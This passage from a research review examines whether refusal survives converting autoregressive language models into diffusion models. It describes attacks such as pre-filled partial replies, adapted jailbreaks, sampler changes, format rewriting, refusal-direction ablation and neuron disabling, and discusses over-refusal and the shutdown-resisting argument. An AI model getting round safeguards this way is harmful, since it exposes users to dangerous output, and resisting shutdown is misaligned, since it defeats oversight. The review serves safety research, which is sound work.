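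He and colleagues also offer a mechanism. At each denoising step, they sampled several possible replies and calculated the share that contained no phrase from a list of refusals and warnings. They call this share the safety distance, and it generally fell as denoising went on, in Dream as well as in both LLaDA models. They then assume that each step shrinks the distance by some factor:

$$D_{\text{after}} \leq \alpha_t \, D_{\text{before}}, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha_t < 1$$

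The final distance is then at most the starting distance times all of the factors. If an attack pushed the distance to 0.8 and each of 32 steps multiplied it by 0.97, it would end at about 0.8 × 0.97³² = 0.30, and more steps would lower it further.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption. The researchers estimate the factors from the same decline the formula is supposed to explain, so the formula describes the decline but doesn't show its cause. The assumption also doesn't always hold. When the researchers placed a harmful request inside a larger harmless task, the distance on LLaDA-1.5 stayed high throughout, and a judge rated 87% of the replies to JailbreakBench requests as harmful.

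The measure could produce some of the decline. Early in denoising, nearly every position is still blank, so each sampled reply fills many positions independently and may garble its refusal phrases. In the two-word example, "Sorry, no" appears in 81% of replies when both positions are blank and in 90% once the sampler has committed to one of them. The measured distance therefore falls from 0.19 to 0.10, although the model's tendency to refuse has not increased.

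It is also unclear what "correcting" unsafe text means in these models. He et al. observed words like "Sure" in early steps that a refusal had replaced by the end. But in the usual method for LLaDA and similar models, as Yamabe and Sakuma describe it, a word never changes once the model has filled it in. The words that disappeared must have been tentative predictions for positions that were still blank. DiffusionGemma can revise any word in the block it is writing, so it could replace unsafe words it had already filled in. The measurements of safety distance cover only LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream.

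Reply length also complicates the comparison. He et al. allowed 128 tokens, and a judge found 33% of LLaDA's replies harmful under PAIR on HarmBench. The Yonsei researchers allowed 512 tokens and found a rate of 77.5% with the same attack and test set. They also found that shorter limits lowered LLaDA-1.5's rate, so the 128-token limit may explain some of the resistance that He et al. measured.

The results contain good evidence that training matters. All three models used the same reply length and number of steps, yet when the harmful request was inside a larger task, LLaDA gave harmful responses on JailbreakBench 86% of the time and Dream 33%. If denoising were the main source of safety, the two rates should have been much closer. Dream's lower rate can't be attributed to conversion, though, because Dream probably learned to refuse after it was converted.

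### Replies that are already partly filled in

Diffusion models with safety training can give harmful answers when part of the reply is already in place. In *A2D*'s tests, this raised Dream's harmful-response rate from 0.2% on plain requests to 84.4%.

LLaDA reached 82.9% on the same test, so the weakness doesn't require an autoregressive source. Yamabe and Sakuma trace it to a gap in safety training. Developers usually train a diffusion model to produce a safe reply starting from all blanks, which doesn't necessarily make a harmful answer less likely from any other state. The model never learns to recover from a partial reply that already leans toward compliance.

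A converted model's safety training may have an even wider gap. The original autoregressive model was trained to refuse only when the reply was empty or only its beginning was written. That training didn't include replies with words in the middle and blanks on either side, although developers can train the model to refuse from partly filled replies after conversion.

### Why an early refusal protects more

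A diffusion model can generate later parts of a reply before its opening words, so where a refusal appears in the reply and when the model generates it can have separate effects.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of position by fixing the same short refusal at different places in a 128-token reply before denoising began. These are the harmful-response rates on StrongREJECT for the base versions of LLaDA and Dream:

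| Position of the refusal | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| At the start | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| A quarter of the way through | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Halfway through | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 41.9% | 60.4% |

The refusal was in place before the first step in every case, so only its position varied. Placing it at the start of the reply cut Dream's rate by 56 points, but placing it three-quarters of the way through cut the rate by only 6. Dream's base version is especially relevant because it had been through conversion but not the later fine-tuning.

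To test whether timing mattered, the researchers made the sampler commit to "sorry" or "can't" at a chosen step if the model was already predicting that word somewhere. In the base models, committing very early reduced harmful answers, but the benefit gradually disappeared after the eighth step. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaDA when they inserted "Sorry" at different steps in responses to jailbreak requests.

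Refusal therefore protects most when it comes early in the reply and early in denoising. A left-to-right model always generates its opening words first, but a converted model may fill them in late.

Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that in some failures, the weights favor refusal for a while but the sampler never commits to it. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, a refusal word was at some point the model's top prediction for one of the first 16 positions. The sampler committed to such a word in only 4.1% of them, compared with 98% of safe replies. The refusal signal lasted about 21 steps in safe replies and 7 in unsafe ones. Dream's results were similar.

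The 98% may be too high, because the refusal words for the two models include ordinary ones like "information", "but" and "provide". Wang and colleagues removed words that were also common in replies to harmless prompts, but those prompts were programming exercises, where such words are rare anyway. The difference in how long the signal lasted is better evidence, since they measured it the same way for safe and unsafe replies.

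They then changed only the rule for committing words, so the sampler would keep a refusal word if the signal lasted several steps. On HarmBench's plain requests, the harmful-response rate fell from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream and from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA. On StrongREJECT, LLaDA gave one more harmful reply than before. Because the weights were held fixed, these results are direct evidence that the sampler affects refusal, although the effect is modest.

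A converted model's block size limits how much it can write out of order. Fast-dLLM v2 uses blocks of 32 tokens, so it can't write a page of instructions before it writes the opening. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens, so it can write a short set of instructions before it finishes the opening, though it can also revise what it has written.

### What is inherited, gained and newly exposed

Refusal of plain requests is the part of robustness most likely to be inherited. The results for Fast-dLLM v2 are consistent with that, but without the left-to-right run, they can't show how much of its refusal comes from its weights. Dream's failure to write backward is clearer evidence of inheritance, though Dream inherited a tendency to write forward rather than a safety behavior. That tendency might protect refusal, because a model that writes its opening first can still refuse in its opening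 words. If so, a developer who trained the tendency away to make the model faster could weaken refusal without changing any safety data.

The safety gains are harder to attribute to diffusion. Attacks built for autoregressive models often do worse on diffusion models, but Yamabe and Sakuma's results suggest that this is largely because the attacks aren't adapted to them. This mismatch might stop careless attackers, but someone who adapts the attack can recover most of the lost success. The improved commitment rule gives a gain that doesn't depend on the attack being poorly adapted, but a developer has to add the rule separately from the conversion.

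The clearest new safety risk after conversion is that someone can fill in part of the model's reply in advance. Autoregressive models have a related weakness, because someone who controls the first few words of a reply can make a later refusal less likely. With a diffusion model, they can set words anywhere in the reply, including in places that the original model's refusal training never covered. The sampler is a smaller risk. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can change the order in which words are filled in or the number committed per step, and a safety test at the developer's recommended settings doesn't cover those changes.

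## Checking whether the internal refusal mechanism was inherited

Fast-dLLM v2 refuses plain harmful requests about as often as its source, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The source's refusal mechanism may have survived the conversion intact, or the conversion may have damaged it and the model may have learned to refuse again from its new instruction data. The replies could look the same in both cases, so telling the two cases apart requires looking inside the models.

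If the converted model inherited its refusal mechanism, it should refuse roughly the same kinds of request as the source model, and tools for monitoring refusal in the source might work on it with little change. A mechanism relearned from the new data might cover only the kinds of request that appeared in that data.

### Safety neurons and the refusal direction

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward part contains thousands of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation.

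Dumitrescu and colleagues looked for safety neurons among these units. They ran each model on 14,000 harmful and harmless prompts, averaged each neuron's activation over the prompt, and trained a simple classifier on these averages to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The classifier assigns each neuron a weight, and they counted the top 0.8% of neurons in each layer as safety neurons, which gave about 4,000 in most of the models and about 3,000 in LLaDA.

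Selecting a fixed percentage of neurons always produces a list, even for a model with no safety training. The listed neurons help detect harmful prompts, but they don't necessarily cause refusal. Some might respond to topics or wording that happen to be common in the harmful prompts.

The refusal direction is a property of the model's internal state, the long list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated it as a difference of means:

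$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} h^{(l)}(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} h^{(l)}(p)$$

Here $H$ is a set of 128 harmful prompts, $B$ is a set of 128 harmless ones, and $h^{(l)}(p)$ is the internal state at layer $l$ after the model has read prompt $p$. The resulting vector points from the average state for harmless prompts toward the average state for harmful ones.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also tested whether the direction affects behavior, because the formula only finds a difference between two sets of prompts. Removing the component along this direction from the internal state mostly eliminated refusal in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the component made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could cause strain.

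### How many safety neurons the models share

Dumitrescu and colleagues compared the neurons they found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with those they found independently in the two diffusion models. A neuron counts as shared if it has the same layer and the same number within that layer in both models. The paper gives no formula for the overlap, but the natural reading is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1|}$$

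where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two models' lists. Since the lists are about the same length, it makes little difference which one goes in the denominator. If the second list were a random 0.8% of each layer, each neuron on the first list would have a 0.8% chance of being on it too.

| Models compared | Reported overlap | Shared neurons, out of about 4,000 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Fast-dLLM v2 | 41.8% | About 1,670 | About 32 |
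| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Dream-Instruct | 30.9% | About 1,240 | About 32 |

The overlaps are about 52 and 39 times what chance would produce. Overlap is also commonly defined as the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear on at least one list. If the researchers used that definition, 41.8% would mean that each model shares about 59% of its list with the other, and the chance level would be 0.4%. The overlap is far above chance under either definition.

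It is harder to say whether a 41.8% overlap is high for a model and its direct descendant. Profiling the same model with different prompts might produce a different list of safety neurons, because neurons with correlated activations can swap ranks. If two such runs on Qwen2.5 overlapped by only 60%, then 41.8% would be most of the overlap one could expect between the two models. Dumitrescu and colleagues report that two ways of setting the cutoff agree on 95.1% of Qwen2.5's safety neurons, but this doesn't test the effect of changing the prompts.

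Disabling neurons identified in Qwen2.5 also removed most refusals in both descendants, while their mathematics scores fell little. This is some direct evidence that the shared neurons serve the same function in each model, which overlap alone doesn't show. The models may share more of the mechanism than the overlap suggests, since a neuron can fall just below the cutoff in one model and still contribute to refusal there.

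### Why zero overlap with other models is a weak control

As a control, Dumitrescu and colleagues included LLaDA and Llama 3 8B, neither of which descends from Qwen2.5. They report 0% overlap and take the contrast as evidence that the converted models inherited their safety neurons.

The numbering of neurons is arbitrary. If someone swapped neurons 5 and 900 in one layer of Qwen2.5, along with their connections, the model would give the same answers, but the two neurons would have different numbers. Two networks trained from different random starting points would have the same function at the same number only by chance. Llama 3 could therefore have a refusal mechanism identical to Qwen2.5's and still show no more overlap in neuron numbers than expected by chance.

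Dumitrescu and colleagues rely on the same fact when they suggest that developers could shuffle the neurons at the start of a conversion as a defense. Shuffling would preserve the model's abilities but make a list of neurons from the source useless. A model converted this way would inherit the whole mechanism but show almost no overlap.

Exactly 0% is slightly odd, because chance alone should produce a couple of dozen matches. The researchers may have rounded the figure or treated networks of different shapes as having no neurons in common. They attribute the result to the difference in architecture.

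The control therefore shows only that the converted models kept their source's neuron numbering, which is expected because they started from copies of its weights. It doesn't show that conversion preserves safety neurons better than other neurons. A better control would use the same pair of models and compare neurons unrelated to safety, such as those that distinguish questions about cooking from questions about law. If those neurons also overlapped by about 42%, the safety result would reflect a general similarity between the two networks.

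### What happened to other mechanisms

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* measures this general similarity for Dream and reports that the pattern of similarity between Dream's layers closely follows that of Qwen2.5, with the most similar layers in nearly the same places.

Specific mechanisms survived less evenly. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-Base on four tasks. For each task, they listed the 1,000 internal connections in each model that contributed most to the correct answer. They divided the number of connections on both lists by the number that appeared on either list. They also calculated the average depth of the important parts, where a lower number means an earlier layer.

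| Task | Shared connections | Average depth in Qwen2.5 | Average depth in Dream-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives something in a short story | 19.3% | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Choosing a year later than a given one | 29.0% | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 0.8% | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Filling a gap in the middle of a text | 22.5% | 13.7 | 3.8 |

In the first two tasks, the answer depends mainly on the text before it. In the other two, it depends on constraints across the whole text, and the important computation moved to much earlier layers. The same shift occurred when LLaMA 2 became DiffuLLaMA, although that pair shared fewer connections on every task except the arithmetic one.

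Kong and colleagues didn't test refusal. The decision to refuse depends mostly on the request, which comes before the reply, so refusal might behave more like the first two tasks. But most of the important connections changed even in those tasks. If refusal also moved to earlier layers, the overlap measure would not detect it, because it counts only neurons in the same layer.

### The Dream puzzle

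Dumitrescu and colleagues made their source list of safety neurons from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Fast-dLLM v2 was converted from. Dream, however, almost certainly came from the base version, so it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct share a starting point but learned separately to refuse. Yet about 31% of Dream's safety neurons coincide with those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even after a very long conversion. Many of these shared neurons probably already distinguished harmful from harmless text after pretraining. Qwen's safety training and Dream's instruction training would then have used the same neurons independently.

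Arditi and colleagues compared the refusal directions of four autoregressive chat models with the internal states of the corresponding base models. In the base models, as in the chat models, harmful prompts produced states that pointed strongly along the refusal direction and harmless prompts did not. The researchers concluded that safety training uses an existing direction instead of creating a new one.

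*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a refusal direction computed from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B generally controlled refusal poorly in the fine-tuned versions. Tests with small Qwen and mid-sized Gemma models gave the same result. A direction computed from the instruction-tuned model does work in the base model. These findings are compatible if pretraining teaches a model to recognize harm and safety training then refines that recognition and connects it to refusal. But researchers still disagree about how much of the refusal mechanism exists before safety training.

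Behavioral evidence also suggests that pretraining has a lasting influence. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave each of 75 one-billion-parameter base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. The failure rates had a correlation of 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run and 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

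So two models can have very similar refusal behavior because they share a base model, even though neither inherited its safety training from the other. These models were small and had the same safety data, unlike Dream and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so those two may well resemble each other less.

This explanation also weakens the evidence that Fast-dLLM v2 inherited its refusal mechanism. If neurons from pretraining can account for an overlap of 30.9% in Dream, they might also account for much of the 41.8% in Fast-dLLM v2. The extra 11 points could come from inherited safety training or from Fast-dLLM v2's much shorter conversion.

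### An experiment that could solve it

Interpreting the overlap requires a list of safety neurons for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which is missing. If that list were almost the same as the one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, overlap could not show whether safety training survived, because safety training would barely have changed the list. If the two lists differed substantially, researchers could focus on the neurons that appear only on the Instruct list, since those are the ones safety training made important.

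They could then look for these neurons in three converted models. Dream-Base is especially useful because it hasn't had the later instruction training.

| Fast-dLLM v2 | Dream-Base | Dream-Instruct | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Few | Fast-dLLM v2 inherited effects of safety training, and Dream reuses neurons from pretraining |
| Many | Few | Many | Dream's instruction training made the same neurons important again |
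| Many | Many | Many | Dream started from the instruction-tuned version after all |
| Few | Few | Few | Neither conversion preserved this part of the mechanism |

The number would count as "many" only if it exceeded both chance and the variation between repeated measurements of the same model. Even then, finding the neurons in Fast-dLLM v2 would not rule out relearning, because its conversion data might have included refusals.

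The cleanest experiment would convert the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with the same settings and the same data, with all refusals removed. The two diffusion models would then differ only in their source's instruction and safety training. If the one from the instruction-tuned source refused more and had more of the added neurons, some effect of that training must have survived the conversion. The experiment would take far less compute with Fast-dLLM v2's method than with Dream's.

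### A refusal direction in LLaDA

Overlap between neurons depends on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. A second way to compare models is by their refusal direction, which also exists in at least some diffusion models.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) applied the difference-of-means method to LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5. Computing the directions took only one pass over each prompt, without denoising or generating a reply. LLaDA normally refused 97 of 100 harmful requests. When the component along the best direction was removed from its activations, it refused none, and the share of replies that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 99% to 16%. Refusal in LLaDA therefore depends largely on a single direction, as it does in many autoregressive models. The same direction worked in English and Chinese, so it probably reflects more than particular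 English words.

The evidence is weaker for a third model, MMaDA, which refused only 26% of the requests to begin with. Its results also pointed less clearly to particular layers or positions than LLaDA's did.

Because LLaDA uses two-way attention, the internal states at tokens before a request can reflect the request itself. A refusal direction calculated at those positions worked almost as well as one calculated after the request. DiffusionGemma processes its prompt from left to right, so the earlier positions should be useless for calculating a refusal direction.

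In these experiments, intervening at the prompt positions produced most of the effect, while intervening only at the reply positions did much less. Early denoising steps mattered more than late ones. Refusal in LLaDA therefore seems to depend heavily on how the model processes the request. If this also holds for converted models, changes to how they process the prompt could threaten refusal more than changes to the order in which they generate text.

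### Why the direction did not transfer to Llama 3

Shnaidman and colleagues also applied LLaDA's direction to Llama 3 8B and found no measurable change in refusal. They conclude that how a model represents refusal depends on its architecture.

The failed transfer between Llama 3 and LLaDA is consistent with the overlap between Qwen2.5 and its descendants, because LLaDA doesn't descend from Llama 3. The axes of a model's internal state depend largely on its own training, so a direction from one model usually has no meaning in a separately trained one. The transfer would probably have failed between two separately trained autoregressive models as well, so the result doesn't show that diffusion was responsible.

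Other researchers have transferred refusal between separately trained models by first working out how one model's internal states correspond to the other's. Chang and colleagues cite one study that did this with a rotation and another that used a learned map. The test that copied LLaDA's direction into Llama 3 skipped this step, so it could fail even if the two models had equivalent mechanisms.

### The missing test on a source and its descendant

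Conversion starts from a copy of the source model's weights, so the source and converted models begin with the same axes and their directions can be compared directly. The obvious pair is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Fast-dLLM v2. Researchers would calculate the refusal direction in both models, at the same layer and position, and measure the cosine similarity. They would also test whether the source's direction affects refusal in the converted model.

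Calculating refusal directions for the autoregressive model, which is half of this work, is already routine. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) did so for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model's internal state has 3,584 numbers at each position, and two random directions in a space of that size would almost always be close to perpendicular.

Comparisons from two other papers would help to interpret the result. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recalculated refusal directions with resampled data and found similarities mostly above 0.9, although some layers of Qwen3-8B were between 0.7 and 0.8. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal within Gemma 2 9B, including refusals of harmful requests and of requests too vague to answer.

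| Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two random directions with 3,584 numbers | Usually between −0.03 and 0.03 |
| Two kinds of refusal within Gemma 2 9B | Typically 0.4 to 0.6 |
| The same model's direction, recalculated | Mostly above 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Fast-dLLM v2 | Not measured |

A similarity near 0.9 would be strong evidence that conversion preserved the direction, but a value near 0.5 would be ambiguous. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their different directions to a model's internal state had nearly the same effect, increasing refusal of harmful and harmless requests together. A direction could therefore change considerably and still control refusal.

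In their experiments, removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in several other categories, such as those that lacked necessary information. A single direction can therefore miss some kinds of refusal. A converted model might keep the general ability to refuse but lose some of the distinctions that determine when it refuses. Calculating a separate direction for each kind of harmful request would help detect this loss.

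The test would need two more models. The first is the version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Wu and colleagues trained on the same data with next-token prediction, which would separate the effect of the data from the effect of switching to diffusion. The second is the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. If its refusal direction matched Fast-dLLM v2's as well as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's did, the match could come entirely from pretraining, and the Dream puzzle would apply here too.

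### Which layers carry refusal

Knowing where refusal is located in a model would show which parts must stay intact during conversion. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) studied this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They used two pairs of autoregressive models, one based on Qwen2 and one on Llama 3.1.

Feed-forward weights mattered much more than attention weights for restoring refusal. In the Qwen2 pair, the researchers selected 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. Copying all the feed-forward weights restored refusal for 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights restored it for only 8. Copying the feed-forward weights also caused more over-refusal, with 33 of 100 harmless requests refused, compared with 2. The researchers chose these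 requests to reveal differences between the two models, so the figures don't show how often either would refuse in ordinary use.

Zong and colleagues then divided the feed-forward weights into groups of four layers. They combined groups by adding whichever one increased refusal the most at each step, and repeated this search on three test sets for each pair. All six searches chose layers 8 to 11 first. These layers restored more refusals on their own than any other group, but still only 13 of the 100. Six of the seven groups together restored 64, slightly more than all seven. Refusal therefore seems to be concentrated in the middle of the network but to depend on how several groups of layers work together.

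In LLaDA, by contrast, Shnaidman and colleagues found that the middle and later layers mattered most. The two results may be compatible, because weights in one layer can create a signal that later layers strengthen and use. The models also differ, so different layers may matter in LLaDA.

In *Efficient-DLM*, converting models to two-way attention over the whole text changed their feed-forward weights more than converting them to block diffusion did. Since feed-forward weights are important for refusal, a change in the attention pattern could damage refusal through weights that aren't directly involved in attention.

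Researchers could use the copying method to test this on a converted model by putting Fast-dLLM v2's feed-forward weights from layers 8 to 11 into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has the same structure, and changing nothing else. If the hybrid still wrote coherent text but refused much less often, conversion must have changed something in those layers that refusal depends on. If it refused as before, the same test on other groups of layers would show whether the damage was elsewhere.

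## Comparing the survival of safety with the survival of capability

Whether refusal survives conversion also bears on a broader argument about AI risk, which applies to conversions as follows:

1. A model's capabilities carry over to new conditions better than its alignment does. Alignment here means doing what the developers intended, and refusing harmful requests is one part of it.
2. A change of training method is a new condition of this kind.
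3. A change of training method may therefore leave a model capable but without its safeguards.

The first premise has a long history in AI safety. The second extends it to a case that its best-known defender didn't discuss.

### The "sharp left turn"

Nate Soares defends this view in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI system will generalize so well beyond its training that it masters fields like physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment will fail to generalize with it. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

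The main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favored humans who left more descendants, and humans evolved hunger and a sex drive as a result. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept enjoying food and invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

Soares also gives reasons to expect capability to survive where safety does not. Many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, and these lessons have a simple logical structure, so training keeps pulling systems toward them, but nothing comparable pulls a system's goals toward what people want. A capable system also has reasons to resist some constraints. For example, shutdown would stop it from achieving almost any goal.

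In this account, the trigger is a leap in capability, which conversion doesn't provide. But part of the reasoning applies without a leap, because continued training on almost any text can repair general abilities, while repairing refusal requires text that contains refusals. Refusal should therefore fall more than capability during conversion, especially if the new data contains few refusals.

### The main replies

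Many critics reject the analogy with evolution. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap in capability had causes specific to evolution, so it gives no reason to expect a similar leap in AI training. Soares mentions a related objection, that the invention of culture may explain the human advantage, but declines to argue it at length.

A commenter on the post makes a different objection, that a system could learn to think accurately long before it learns to pursue goals with determination, even if the two abilities share a deep structure. The commenter compares this to matter and energy, which are equivalent, although the industrial revolution gave people huge amounts of energy without letting them create matter. If AI is similar, systems could become very useful to science before they had any tendency to resist their constraints.

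Others, including Beren Millidge, reverse the first premise and argue that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. One argument is that a model's goals depend on its understanding of the world, so better understanding should also help it apply those goals in new situations. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of human supervision, though its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Conversion is closely supervised, since developers choose the data and can test the model at any point. If the review is right, conversion is one of the easier cases for alignment.

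### Fast-dLLM v2 kept both

Fast-dLLM v2 and its source, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are the only pair with published figures for both refusal and capability. Dumitrescu and colleagues tested both models on the GSM8K mathematics problems without worked examples. The source solved 78.5% and the converted model 78.4%, a difference of two problems if they used the standard set of 1,319. The converted model gave three fewer harmful replies than the source to 313 harmful requests. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes Fast-dLLM v2's loss of quality as minimal.

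Comparing the two changes requires a common scale. One option is to calculate how much of the source's advantage over an untrained model remains:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{converted} - \text{floor}}{\text{source} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score of a model without the ability. For GSM8K it is about zero, so retention is 99.8%. The floor for safety is higher because even a model that never learned to refuse gives some harmless replies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Dream-Base replied harmlessly to 33.5% of the same kind of requests, so that figure can serve as a rough floor. The share of harmless replies rose from 92% to 93%, so safety retention is about 102%. Allowing for chance, it could still be about 6 points below mathematics retention. These results rule out a large gap in the predicted direction but not a small one.

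The result also depends on which capability is measured. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the same conversion raised the GSM8K score by 12 points and lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 9. Judged by IFEval, the model lost more capability than safety, the opposite of the prediction. But the conversion data may have included refusals, so this comparison doesn't test the case where the predicted loss is largest.

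### Dream's low mathematics score is misleading

Dream-Instruct seems to contradict the prediction more strongly. Dumitrescu and colleagues found that it solved only 51.8% of GSM8K problems but gave harmful replies less often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (1.9% versus 8.0%). Conversion appears to have reduced capability and improved safety.

Ye and colleagues give figures for both stages of Dream's training, and these suggest a different explanation.

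| Test | Qwen2.5 base | Dream-Base | Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | Dream-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 81.0 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 41.1 | 39.6 | 75.5 | 39.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.9 | 69.5 | 76.6 | 67.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.7 | 57.9 | 84.8 | 55.5 |

The Dream and Qwen2.5 base models score similarly on all four tests, so capability mostly survived the conversion training on 580 billion tokens. Large gaps appear only after instruction training, which included reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5 but not for Dream. Dream-Instruct's GSM8K score is 81.0 here but 51.8 in the other team's evaluation, presumably because the two teams used different prompts or sampler settings.

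Dream's capability fell behind mainly because of weaker training after conversion, and it probably learned to refuse in that same training, so its results don't test the prediction. They do show that refusal can be easier to teach than mathematics. Fine-tuning on 1.8 million examples was enough to make Dream refuse most harmful requests, but it didn't improve its score on MATH.

Some of Dream's apparent safety is also excessive caution. Lee and colleagues measured an over-refusal rate of 33% on XSTest, the highest of the three diffusion models they compared. They didn't test Dream's autoregressive relative, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it is unclear whether Dream is the more cautious of the two.

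### DiffusionGemma lost capability unevenly

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* has the most detailed capability results for any converted model. In thinking mode, DiffusionGemma scored 77.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, and Gemma 4 scored 82.6%. DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right, so readers can separate the loss that comes with the new weights from the loss that comes with denoising.

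| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, denoising | Loss from weights | Loss from denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| IFEval | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| BigBench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
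| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 4.1 | 15.1 |

DiffusionGemma kept nearly all of its ability in school mathematics but lost 19 points in competition mathematics, mostly because of denoising. Shorter reasoning may explain some of the loss. On seven benchmarks, Gemma 4 averaged 7,207 tokens per answer, while DiffusionGemma averaged 5,184 when writing from left to right and 4,001 with denoising. Its developers also blame a fairly short first training stage and a second stage tuned more for speed than for quality.

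Google has published no safety figures for this pair, so nobody outside the company can say whether refusal fell by more or less than these scores. The uneven losses suggest that a comparison could mislead if the safety and capability tests differ in difficulty. Refusing a plainly worded harmful request takes one sentence and may be as easy for Gemma 4 as school mathematics. If so, it could survive almost completely while harder judgments, such as recognizing a harmful purpose spread over a long conversation, deteriorate as much as competition mathematics. Comparing easy refusals with hard mathematics would then make safety look more robust than capability.

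### When usefulness adapts and refusal lags

The strongest evidence for the first premise comes from a different kind of change than diffusion conversion. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) rewrote text using simple, reversible rules that kept its meaning but made it look unlike ordinary language. They then taught safety-trained models to work with the rewritten text, translated the replies back into ordinary text and scored them.

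The most relevant experiment trained Llama 3 8B only on harmless examples in the new format. Each test had 100 questions, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Test | Before training, ordinary text | After training, ordinary text | After training, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.7% | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 84.3% | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| MMLU | 50.7% | 42.3% | 41.7% |
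| Harmful-response rate | 0.0% | 1.7% | 40.3% |

Before training, the model scored zero on all four tests in the new format because it couldn't use the format. Afterward it was about as useful in the new format as in ordinary text, but it gave harmful answers far more often. It still refused nearly all harmful requests in ordinary text, so training hadn't erased refusal, but the model hadn't learned to refuse as reliably in the new format.

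Other models showed similar gaps, although harmful examples made up a tenth of the training data in the main fine-tuning comparison. GPT-4.1 mini's harmful-response rate was 13.3% in ordinary text and 74.3% in the new format. Mistral 7B was an exception because it already gave harmful answers to about 80% of requests in ordinary text, which left little room for an increase. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was another exception because it lost capability as well as safety in the new format, with its GSM8K score falling from 75.0% to 4.7%.

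The effect occurs even when the weights don't change. Gemini 3 Flash learned the format from examples in its prompt. Its harmful-response rate rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while its scores on the three capability tests fell by at most 7.3 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's harmful-response rate rose from zero to 12%.

### Why changing the format differs from changing the objective

In these experiments, harmful requests no longer looked like the ones in the models' safety training, but the models still predicted the next token, using the same attention pattern and writing order. Conversion leaves the request in plain language but changes the model's weights and the way it writes the reply.

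This could explain why Fast-dLLM v2 shows no comparable gap. If a model learns to refuse by associating certain kinds of text with refusal, rewriting a request removes the text it learned to refuse, while converting the model leaves the request unchanged. Refusals in Fast-dLLM v2's training data would explain the result equally well.

The partly filled reply is the one part of the input that becomes unfamiliar in a conversion. If converted models have a gap like Llama 3's, it is most likely to appear there.

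### What conversions can't test

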